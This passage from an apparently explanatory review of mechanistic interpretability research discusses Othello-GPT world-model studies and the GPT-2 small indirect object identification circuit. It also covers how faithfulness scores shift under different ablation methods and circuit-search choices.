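Rare errors can produce a low compression score, so the score of 0.50 for random walks does not mean that half the map is missing. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories and scored the pair 0 if any of them mismatched. To take invented figures as an example, a model that misjudged one turn in 1,000 would pass only 0.999⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 41 per cent of the time if the samples contained 900 turns. But the model's errors do not seem to be random. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's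 own error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to Manhattan than the model's was.

### Which distinctions a model carries into a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ask how a model generalises when researchers retrain it on a small new task. For a game such as Othello, they give each board position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on some examples, and look at its answers for other move sequences. They repeat this with many sets of labels. If m(x) is the retrained model's answer for sequence x and φ(x) is the true board, the two measures are

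R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

IB stands for inductive bias, the kind of function a learner tends to adopt when the data leave several possibilities open. R-IB is high when sequences that reach the same board get the same answer. D-IB is low when different boards tend to get the same answer. The measures use the board only to check whether two sequences reach the same one, so it makes no difference whether the model encodes discs as black and white or as mine and yours.

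Vafa and colleagues found only a weak bias towards the Othello board. The retrained models tended instead to group positions by their legal next moves, so two different boards with the same legal moves were likely to get the same answer. Similarly, they found that a model trained on planetary orbits predicted the orbits accurately, but after it was fine-tuned to predict forces, its answers implied a law of gravity unlike Newton's.

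It is understandable that a model trained only to predict legal moves groups Othello positions by their legal moves, since its last layers have to produce that information. This result does not conflict with the probe results, since probes can also recover the board from those layers. But it suggests that a model can have the board in its activations without relying on it for a new task, which counts against Othello-GPT having a "world model" in the stronger sense of knowledge that transfers to other tasks.

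### One model trained on several sets of rules

Chawla and colleagues trained each model on a mixture of two games to see whether it would learn two separate boards. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour. In another, DelFlank, players place discs next to ones they already have, and trapped discs disappear. A third, Iago, is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled.

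The models mostly used one representation of the board across games. Edits with a probe trained on ordinary Othello worked nearly as well in the variants as edits with the variant's own probe. The model had learned the same arrangement of squares for the Othello and Iago vocabularies, but represented it in different directions. The probe directions for the two games were no more similar than chance, at 0.03, where 1 means identical. After a single rotation of each layer's activation space, their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions.

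The same moves can produce different boards in ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip. The researchers gave the model move sequences that were legal in both games and measured how it split probability between next moves that were legal in only one of them. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello received a 0.48 share. The researchers then steered a small circuit consisting of the layer-4 MLP, one attention head in layer 5 and the layer-5 MLP. Steering towards ordinary Othello raised that share to 0.68, and steering towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 0.01. Steering the next most important head in layer 5 did not change the share.

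The model behaved differently with DelFlank. After about 12 moves, a sequence that is legal in both games almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello. On such sequences, the layer-5 probe was about 67 per cent accurate for the DelFlank board, compared with 99 per cent for the ordinary board. The model seems to have settled on one game early and then tracked the other board less and less accurately.

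These results make it less likely that the board representation is a by-product of tricks for a single game, because a model trained on two games uses much of the same structure for both. But the study tested only one architecture and equal mixtures of two games, so mixtures with more games or uneven proportions could lead to more separate structure.

### When a readable board is one that researchers can edit

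Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, changed the rules of Othello and trained a separate model on each version. They flipped one disc after 20 moves and checked whether the model's next-move probabilities matched the legal moves on the new board. Their main score is

Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new)

where d_old and d_new measure how far the edited prediction is from the correct predictions for the old and new boards, on the squares where the two differ. A score of −1 means that the prediction still matches the old board, and +1 that it matches the new one. They counted an edit as a success at +0.4 or above, provided that the error over the whole output fell by at least a quarter.

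They tried three ways to edit the model's activations. In the first, they moved an activation along a linear probe's directions, and in the second, they followed the gradient of a nonlinear probe. For the third, they trained a small network, called an inverse map, to turn a board into an activation, then used its output to replace the model's own activation at one layer. In the table from Brodjian and colleagues, a probe score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always giving each square's most common state.

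| Rules | Linear probe | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, with flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The first row confirms the original editing result in a newly trained model from a group that shares no authors with the earlier Othello papers. The other rows show more clearly than the earlier studies could that a probe can read the board even when edits to it fail, with perfect probe accuracy and no successful edits in the last version.

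Brodjian and colleagues explain this with the causal state, the smallest summary of the history that predicts the future as well as the full history does. Two histories share a causal state when they predict the same future, and the compression test uses a similar principle. With standard placement and no flips, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's square determines its colour. The model therefore does not need to represent colour separately, and its training data contain no examples of what would follow if a disc had the other colour.

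This explanation fits less well with the version that has adjacent placement and no flips, where the legal moves still depend on who owns which disc, so the model needs the colours. Edits failed when they used one probe or map for all stages of the game, but an inverse map fitted only to the moment of the edit reached +0.86. A failed edit may therefore mean that the method was too crude to capture how the model stores the board at different stages.

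Differences in method may also explain an apparent disagreement with *MetaOthello*. Chawla and colleagues could edit the board with linear probes in DelFlank, which also uses adjacent placement. But they edited all eight layers at once, in models that had also trained on another game, while Brodjian and colleagues changed one layer in their linear edits.

In the standard game, edits worked best after the fourth and fifth of the model's eight layers and failed from the sixth onwards. Brodjian and colleagues conclude that the model compresses the move history into a board by the middle layers and then computes the legal moves from it. This need not conflict with the finding that the legal moves often come before the board, because that pattern begins after move 20, where they made their edits.

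A successful edit does not always mean that the model contains the state the researcher had in mind. In Rayworld, a simulated scene of moving discs, inverse maps could set the model's next frame from the discs' positions, but edits along the probes' directions failed. The inverse map seems to have worked by writing a partly finished picture of the next frame. This is less of a worry for standard Othello, because edits along the probes' directions also worked there.

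### Whether local rules exclude a world model

One argument against Othello-GPT having a coherent world model is that such a model should include a general idea of what it means to trap and flip discs. The rule for neuron 421 covers only a few squares in one line. A model made of thousands of such rules could perform well on common positions and still have nothing that corresponds to the rules of the game. It would also make mistakes that a short program implementing the rules would not, and Othello-GPT does occasionally choose an illegal move. The results on fine-tuning and late-game shortcuts fit this view, since they suggest the model relies on whatever is enough for its training task.

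The opposing argument is that the local rules all contribute to one shared representation. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes a world model as a kind of modularity, in which many early circuits compute one representation and many later circuits use it. Neuron 421 fits this description. Its output moves the activations along the directions for three squares, and later components can use the state of those squares regardless of which rule produced it. The successful edits, including those to boards that no real game could reach, are also evidence against local rules that map past moves directly to future ones.

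The model's architecture also makes local rules weaker evidence against general structure. A transformer that processes the whole move history in eight layers has to check many squares and directions at once, so even a systematic method might need separate neurons for different parts of the board.

The second argument seems stronger for most uses of the term. The weak sense and the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg both concern what the activations contain, and neither requires the model to compute the board by a short method. A model that relies on local rules can also use its board and behave coherently, and the model trained on random games does well on both requirements. Local rules conflict with the term "world model" only if it also implies that the model has learned the general rules of Othello, for which the evidence is much weaker.

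Othello-GPT's rare illegal moves could provide a better test. If the model computes the board mostly with local rules, these mistakes should cluster in positions where several known rules fail together. The interim report suggested studying the errors for this reason, but the rules researchers have traced so far cover too little of the board to predict where most errors should occur.

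## The indirect object identification circuit and the three tests its authors set

While the debate over Othello-GPT is mostly about what a model represents, the best-known circuit claim is about which components carry out a task in ordinary English. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". In 2024 Miller and colleagues described the circuit as the most studied in any language model.

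Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random first names, places and objects, with the two names in either order. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the other 99.3 per cent of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

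The correct name's average probability was only 49 per cent, since many other words can follow "gave a drink to". This may explain why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80 per cent for the model on the task. That figure probably counts an answer as correct only if the name is the model's top prediction among all tokens.

### Three steps and seven classes of heads

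Wang and colleagues argue that the model's method amounts to a short algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They attribute this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sort those 26 into seven classes. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
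|---|---|---|
| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | At "went", record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | At the second "John", attend to "went", the word after the first |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | At the final "to", turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
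| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | At the final "to", lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Mostly take over when the name movers are ablated |

The duplicate token and induction heads both write a signal at the second "John" indicating that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred. The S-inhibition heads carry this signal to the final "to", where it influences which name the name movers attend to.

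When a word recurs, an induction head normally helps predict the word that followed it before, which in this sentence would be "went". In the IOI circuit, its output instead serves as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how it does this.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. With ordinary activation patching, they could not distinguish a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through later heads, because everything after the patch responds to it. They therefore introduced path patching, which isolates the effect of one component on another. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later extended the method to any set of paths through a network.

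Suppose the question is whether L8H6 changes where the name mover L9H9 attends. An attention head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position it can read from. The match between query and key determines the attention weight, and the values are what the head copies. The experiment therefore has to measure how L8H6 affects L9H9's query at the final "to". It compares the Mary sentence with the earlier one about Gary, Nora and Naomi, which has three unrelated names:

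1. Run the model on both sentences and save the output of every head.
2. Run it again on the Mary sentence, but give L8H6 its output from the Gary sentence. Hold all other heads at their saved Mary values, let the MLPs recompute, and record the query that L9H9 would now compute.
3. Run the Mary sentence once more, changing only that query. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

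Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks any influence that L8H6 has on L9H9 through a third head. Routes through MLPs remain open, so a "direct" effect in this method can include influence that passes through an MLP. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 sentence pairs.

### Evidence for what the heads do

Wang and colleagues patched the paths from each head to the logits and found that L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 contributed most to the right answer. These three heads, the name movers, put an average of 59 per cent of their attention on the indirect object. To test whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name early in the model, applied the weights that determine what each head writes, and converted the result into token scores. For each name mover, the name was among the top five tokens in more than 95 per cent of samples,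 against less than 20 per cent for an average head.

L10H7 and L11H10 instead lowered the score of the name they attended to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedges against wrong predictions. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) later explained L10H7 as suppressing tokens that earlier layers predict and that have already occurred in the text.

Working backward from the name movers, Wang and colleagues next found the four S-inhibition heads. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The heads could be sending the name to avoid (a token signal) or its place in the sentence (a position signal). To separate the two, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. Swapping "Mary" and "John" in the first clause, for example, changes where the first "John" is but not which name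 is the subject.

Reversing the position signal alone took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Reversing the token signal alone lowered it only to 1.77, and reversing both took it to −3.16. Wang and colleagues found that a simple sum describes the results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok

Each S is +1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and S_tok is 0 when the names are unrelated. The sum is within half a point of the result for all six combinations they tested. Position therefore matters more than the name itself, which one would not expect from the three-step algorithm. "Discard John" means something closer to "avoid the place where the repeated name first occurred".

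Changing the position signal in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads had at least 88 per cent of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not their positions had less than 8 per cent of that effect. This is good evidence that the position signal starts in these earlier heads.

Most of the early heads behave as their labels suggest outside the task. On random token sequences repeated once, the previous token heads L2H2 and L4H11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. Of the three duplicate token heads, L0H1 and L3H0 were among the top three heads in the model for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, but L0H10 did not show this behaviour on random tokens. Wang and colleagues say they lacked time for some checks on the heads' weights.

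### Heads that take over after an ablation

Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, much less than expected if those heads supply the answer. The negative name movers pushed less strongly against the right name, and other heads began to push towards it. This was an early example of what researchers now call self-repair.

Wang and colleagues called eight of these other heads backup name movers. Only four closely resemble the regular name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names, L11H2 attends more to the subject, and L9H7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively. They suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, might have led the model to compensate, but they did not test this.

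*Interpretability in the Wild* classes heads as backup name movers if their effect exceeded 2 per cent and they did not already belong to another class, a cutoff it describes as arbitrary. Its conference abstract counts 28 heads in the circuit rather than 26, so the set of heads seems to have changed during the work. "Backup name mover" is better understood as a label for what happens after an ablation than as a single mechanism.

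### The reference prompts

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the heads outside it, as well as the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit does not use them. They took the averages from prompts with three different names, such as the Gary sentence, and computed them separately for each template so that the grammar at each position stayed the same.

Averaging activations over prompts with three different names removes the information that a name was repeated. Ordinary IOI prompts always repeat a name, so a duplicate token head's average activation over them would still carry that information. In an earlier version of the work, the researchers mistakenly averaged over ordinary prompts, and ablating the duplicate token and induction heads appeared to have little effect.

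### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C is left unablated, and F(M) the average for the whole model. Write C∖K for the circuit after ablating a set of heads K, and M∖K for the model after ablating the same set. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit.
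- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads in it for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

A toy model shows why faithfulness is not enough. Suppose it has two separate paths, C₁ and C₂, each made of two heads in sequence. The logit difference is 4 with either path or both, and 0 with neither.

A researcher who finds only C₁ has a perfectly faithful circuit, because F(C₁) and F(M) are both 4, but has missed half of the mechanism. The completeness test detects this omission when K is all of C₁. Ablating those heads leaves the circuit empty, so its score falls to 0, while the model still scores 4 by using C₂. The gap is 4, the largest possible.

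The circuit containing both paths passes the completeness test. Its heads may look unnecessary, though, because ablating any one of them doesn't change the score while the other path works. The minimality test therefore allows ablating a set K of other heads first. If K is C₂, also ablating a head v from C₁ lowers the score from 4 to 0, which shows that v has a function.

### How the circuit scored

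On faithfulness, the gap between the circuit and the model was 0.46, or 13 per cent of the model's logit difference of 3.56, so Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit achieves 87 per cent of the model's performance. This figure is hard to reconcile with their appendix, which lists the circuit's logit difference before any ablation within it as 2.62, only 74 per cent of 3.56. The score also depends heavily on the ablation method, since Miller and colleagues later got results from below 0 to above 100 per cent with other ablations.

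Completeness was harder to test because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets and each class of heads, and the gaps were all small. They then searched for large gaps by building up K one head at a time, choosing from a random sample of heads at each step. The worst set gave a gap of 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the model's logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). A gap of this size could mean that the circuit had almost stopped working while the rest of the model kept working.

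One set from this search contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Since the sets mix several classes of head, they don't point to one missing type of component. Wang and colleagues left finding the cause to future work.

Minimality scores ranged from about 1 to 37 per cent of the model's logit difference. The researchers concluded that every head has a nontrivial effect, but two backup heads, L9H0 and L11H9, only just reach 1 per cent, which is a weak threshold. The test also ignores the direction of an effect. L9H6 passed because ablating it, with the other two name movers ablated, raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, although removing a head that supplies the right answer should have lowered it.

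### A smaller circuit that was more faithful

Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a naive one of 13 heads, which left out the backup name movers, the negative name movers, and three less clear-cut induction and duplicate token heads. The naive circuit's faithfulness gap was about 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. This may be partly because the negative name movers reduce the logit difference, so leaving them out raises it. A researcher judging by faithfulness alone would choose the naive circuit, which has half as many heads.

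The case for the larger circuit therefore rests on completeness. When Wang and colleagues ablated random sets or whole classes, the naive circuit performed much worse than the model under the same ablations, while the full circuit stayed close to it, as expected if the full circuit includes backups that the model uses. But when they searched for bad cases, the gap from the model was similarly large for both circuits, so the 13 heads added to the naive circuit fixed only the failures that the researchers knew to look for.

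### What the circuit leaves unexplained

The 26 heads cannot do the task without the MLPs. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running when they tested the circuit, so the heads and all 12 MLPs together produced the 87 per cent. In separate experiments, ablating the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any one of the other MLPs had little effect, but ablating all 11 at once lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The later MLPs are therefore necessary as a group, but Wang and colleagues don't explain what they do.

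The researchers also used the circuit to predict mistakes. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating the right name should cause errors. They added a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part in which John gives something away. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was only 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors.

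This supports the idea that the model relies on detecting repeats, but also shows that the three-step algorithm is incomplete. The algorithm would discard both names and return no answer, yet the model still preferred the right name about 77 per cent of the time. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which Wang and colleagues' analysis does not cover. They acknowledge that they do not fully understand these cases, and add that someone could have found such simple examples without knowing the circuit.

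"Interpretability in the Wild" claims overall that the circuit does "the bulk of this task" and that the three criteria support its explanation but also expose gaps in it. Among other gaps, the paper acknowledges that it could not explain the MLPs, layer normalisation or why S-inhibition heads attend where they do. It also presents the result as evidence that researchers can understand large models mechanistically. That is a bigger claim, because GPT-2 small was already far smaller than the leading models of 2022. In the paper's first look at GPT-2 medium, some of the heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to either name.

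## Faithfulness measured again with other ablations

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87 per cent for the IOI circuit comes from one ablation test. In July 2024, Miller and colleagues changed only details of the test and got very different scores for the same circuit. They argue that if the original researchers had seen some of those scores, they would have trusted the circuit much less and might have chosen different edges.

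### Six choices in one test

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test by six choices. The table lists them with the options that Wang and colleagues chose.

| Choice | Main options | Test behind the 87 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons | Heads |
| What to replace | Nodes, edges, whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, mean, resample | Mean |
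| Token positions | All alike, or separately as the circuit specifies | Separately |
| Direction | Corrupt a normal run, or repair a corrupted one | Corrupt a normal run |
| Set of components | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

They reviewed seven published studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

The last two choices interact. To show that a circuit is enough for a task, a researcher can ablate everything outside it in a normal run, or insert its normal activations into a run on a corrupted prompt. The second test can be more lenient because all later components read the residual stream, which lets the inserted activations also reach the output through connections that the circuit leaves out.

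### The IOI score under each change

The IOI circuit specifies which heads pass information to which others (its edges), but Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating nodes. Leaving two heads intact also leaves the connection between them intact, whether or not the circuit includes it. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit, the faithfulness score rose substantially. The median was well over 100 per cent when they treated token positions separately, which is the version closest to the original claim. The circuit's edges alone therefore favour the right name by a larger margin than the whole model does, which suggests that connections outside the circuit normally reduce the margin.

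Other changes also moved the score:

- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Ablating at every token position, without the circuit's distinctions between positions, lowered the score.
- Using more three-name prompts to compute the averages raised it. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template. An average over so few prompts may still carry traces of particular names and push the model towards a wrong answer.
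- Prompts that name the giver first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") scored higher than prompts that name the recipient first.

The order of averaging matters too. Suppose the whole model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Wang and colleagues' method averages first and then divides, which gives

(2 + 2) / (4 + 1) = 80%

Dividing first gives 2/4 = 50 per cent on one prompt and 2/1 = 200 per cent on the other, which average to 125 per cent. The circuit therefore exceeds the model by this calculation, although it falls short when the averages are taken before dividing.

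The first calculation is also an average of the two percentages, but it weights each prompt by the model's own logit difference:

(4/5) × 50% + (1/5) × 200% = 80%

The first calculation mostly measures how well the circuit does on prompts where the model is confident. The second counts every prompt equally, but it becomes unstable when the model's logit difference is close to zero. If the model's difference were 0.01 and the circuit's were 2, that prompt would score 20,000 per cent, and Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands. Wang and colleagues' choice therefore seems reasonable, though either average can be near 100 per cent even when few individual prompts are.

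### Two other circuits

The same problems appeared in a circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak described in 2023, from a small attention-only transformer that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Heimersheim and Janiak had specified the circuit's edges and token positions but tested only its nodes, at all positions. When Miller and colleagues tested the edges, mean ablation gave much better scores than resample ablation. Scores fell when they restricted the circuit to its specified positions, so important computation probably happens at other positions too.

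Another case was a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, for recalling whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues replaced mean ablation with resample ablation, accuracy fell to 0 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The reference prompt always named a player of a different sport, so resampling inserted evidence for a wrong answer. This does not refute the original study, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

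### How the ablation helps define the task

Beyond saying that scores are sensitive, Miller and colleagues argue that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher also chooses an ablation. They show this with a tiny transformer whose workings are fully known, because a compiler called Tracr produced its weights from a short program. The model reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

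The disputed edge runs directly from the input to the attention head in the second layer. The model uses this edge only to get each character's position in the string. Resample ablation replaces the edge's value with one from another string. Because positions are the same in every string, the model still works and the edge looks unnecessary. Zero ablation erases the positions and breaks the model, which makes the edge look essential.

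Both results are correct, because the edge belongs in the circuit only if the task includes working out positions rather than taking them as given. The same choice about what the task includes arises for IOI, since a circuit found with zero ablation would also contain the components that make the model output a name at all.

### Published circuits as answer keys

The choice of ablation had already affected how researchers judged automated circuit search. ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, works backwards from the output, ablating one edge at a time and permanently removing it if the output barely changes. Its developers tested it and two other methods on Tracr models, among others. All three methods searched with resample ablation or an approximation to it, but the reference circuits contained the edges that zero ablation requires, and none of the methods fully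 recovered them. When Miller and colleagues rebuilt the reference circuits with resample ablation and made all three methods work on edges, each method recovered them perfectly.

Answer keys for ordinary language models are less certain, because they come from earlier interpretability papers. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, examined what agreement with such a key is worth. They started from edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast method that estimates the effect of corrupting the edge from component u to component v as

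(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ is u's output on the normal prompt, z′ᵤ its output on the corrupted one, and ∇ᵥL the rate at which the loss L changes with v's input. EAP scores all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small with two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. It gives an important edge a score near zero if the loss is flat at the normal prompt but changes on the way to the corrupted one. Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP-IG, which averages the rate of change over several blends of the two prompts.

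Earlier work judged EAP by its overlap with published circuits. Both methods do well on that measure, but their faithfulness differs much more. For choosing the right verb after "The keys on the cabinet", EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the crucial edge from the input to the first MLP too low. Overlap also did not predict whether one task's circuit works on another task. The circuits for naming a word's category and for naming the country of a capital city had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task.

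Hanna and colleagues conclude that overlap with a reference circuit is no substitute for faithfulness. Faithfulness can be measured without a reference circuit, but measuring it requires choosing an ablation. They used edge-level resample ablation, under which both EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6 on IOI, while slower direct patching passed 0.8.

Researchers also use published circuits as answer keys to evaluate AI agents that do interpretability research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave the components of six published circuits to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic. The agent ran its own experiments to determine what each component does, and another model compared its answers with those in the papers. The agent seemed competitive with the human researchers. But when Haklay and colleagues asked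 Claude about the IOI circuit without any experiments, it listed the heads and their roles from memory. The list was nearly right, though it included two extra duplicate token heads.

To test whether the agent relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy on IOI barely changed until more than 70 per cent of the results were scrambled, then fell sharply. An agent that only recited the paper would have stayed accurate, so memory alone cannot explain its performance. At lower levels of scrambling, the agent may have remembered the answers or may have worked them out despite the scrambled results.

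The keys can also be wrong. An earlier paper labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but on 150 samples of ordinary text the previous token received the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. On this measure, which runs from −1 to 1, Wang and colleagues' grouping of the IOI heads scored 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groupings. This is modest but independent support for the original classes.

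### A gentler ablation and a stricter one

If ordinary ablations distort the model, a better replacement value might give a fairer score. In 2024, Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separated two ways in which a replacement can harm performance. It deletes information about the input, which is what the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing, as when a resampled activation makes the model treat the prompt as a different one. To minimise spoofing they replace a component A with the constant that does the least damage:

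a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(X with A set to a), M(X) ) ]

M(X) is the model's normal output on prompt X, L measures how far the ablated output departs from it, and E is the average over prompts for the task. No replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower average loss than the best constant, because any such replacement is either a constant or a random mixture of constants, and a mixture's loss is the average of its constants' losses. Any extra loss from zero, mean or resample ablation therefore comes from spoofing.

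For the median attention head or MLP on IOI, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resample ablation and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. Wang and colleagues' published IOI circuit also compared better with the alternatives under optimal ablation. A search algorithm found smaller circuits with 84 to 85 per cent less loss than theirs under other ablations, but under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size had only 29 per cent less.

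Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, because researchers chose the manual circuit through a careful study of the model. That reasoning again assumes that the published circuit is correct. Another concern is that constants fitted together for thousands of excluded edges might help the remaining circuit in ways that the normal model never does, even though a constant cannot carry information about a particular prompt. Optimal ablation measures how well the model could perform without these components, rather than how it performs in a normal run.

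Causal scrubbing is stricter. As Miller and colleagues describe it, the researcher states what each component does and then replaces its activation with any other that should be equivalent under that hypothesis. If a component only detects whether a number is even, replacing its activation on one even number with its activation on another should not affect the model's performance. The method also separates every path through the model, so it tests the claimed connections as well as the heads.

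A researcher who helped find the IOI circuit later applied causal scrubbing to it at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The circuit kept 50 per cent of the model's logit difference when all MLPs were left unconstrained, and 22 per cent when only direct interactions between heads inside the circuit were allowed. In both cases, the standard deviation across prompts was larger than the score. The researcher thought the explanation was worse than it had seemed from the original score of 87 per cent, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's main claims.

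### Seven choices varied together

Most of these tests change one or two things at a time. Mahale (August 2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices together for the IOI task on GPT-2 small: the search method, ablation, reference prompts, metric, size threshold, prompt format and random seed. Every option came from published work, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run. Mahale wanted to know whether a circuit could support the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A circuit is weak evidence for that purpose if two competent analysts would file different explanations.

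Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short claim about its size and whether early, middle or late layers dominate. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different claims 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common claim, that the circuit is widely distributed and mainly in early layers, accounted for 41 per cent of the results. The claim that it is sparse and in late layers accounted for another 28 per cent.

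The headline result overstates the disagreement, because the circuits differ enormously in size. A third of them had 10 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000. A very small circuit may contain only the last steps of a computation that a large one covers from the start, so "late" and "early" need not contradict each other. Mahale also reports a fairer comparison, which removes size from the claim and compares only circuits of equal size. The claims still differed 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 38.2 per cent for random circuits of matching sizes, so the search does find something real, though less than a reader might hope.

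Standardising the metric helped most, but it lowered the overall disagreement only from 73.2 to 59.4 per cent. Fixing the random seed, which here determines the prompts the search uses, made almost no difference. Mahale regards the study as a companion to 2025 work by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, who treat a circuit as a statistical estimate and analyse its variance. On Mahale's numbers, an analyst who reran one method with new seeds and got stable results would miss most of the uncertainty. The study has a single author and covers one model and one task. It relies on software that Miller and colleagues released, in which one of the seven planned search methods failed to run.

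### When the score prefers a worse circuit

Even with one ablation fixed, the score can mislead in choosing between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, published in October, compared pairs of circuits of equal size. For each circuit they computed a faithfulness score F from how closely its output probabilities match the model's, and a behaviour score Q, in most tasks the share of new prompts on which it gives the model's answer. They count a pair as misranked when

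Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

so that faithfulness prefers W although B behaves more like the model. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs among circuits that four search methods found on four language-model tasks, including IOI. Edge-SP is a method that learns which edges to keep by gradient descent. In brackets is the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from following the score on those pairs.

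| Search method | F with resample ablation | F with mean ablation | F with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 (1.8) | 23.1 (2.6) | 44.1 (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 (1.1) | 46.2 (1.5) | 37.6 (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6 (0.9) | 25.2 (1.3) | 39.9 (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 (2.0) | 18.8 (4.3) | 42.9 (11.8) |

Geng and colleagues always measured Q with resample ablation. The last two columns therefore compare two different ablations, and some disagreement is likely there, as Miller and colleagues would predict. The resample column is the cleaner test, and its losses are small. With 100 test prompts and three replacement prompts for each, a loss of one point is about three answers in 300. Some of these reversals are probably noise, or cases where a circuit matches the probabilities better overall but loses a few near-ties.

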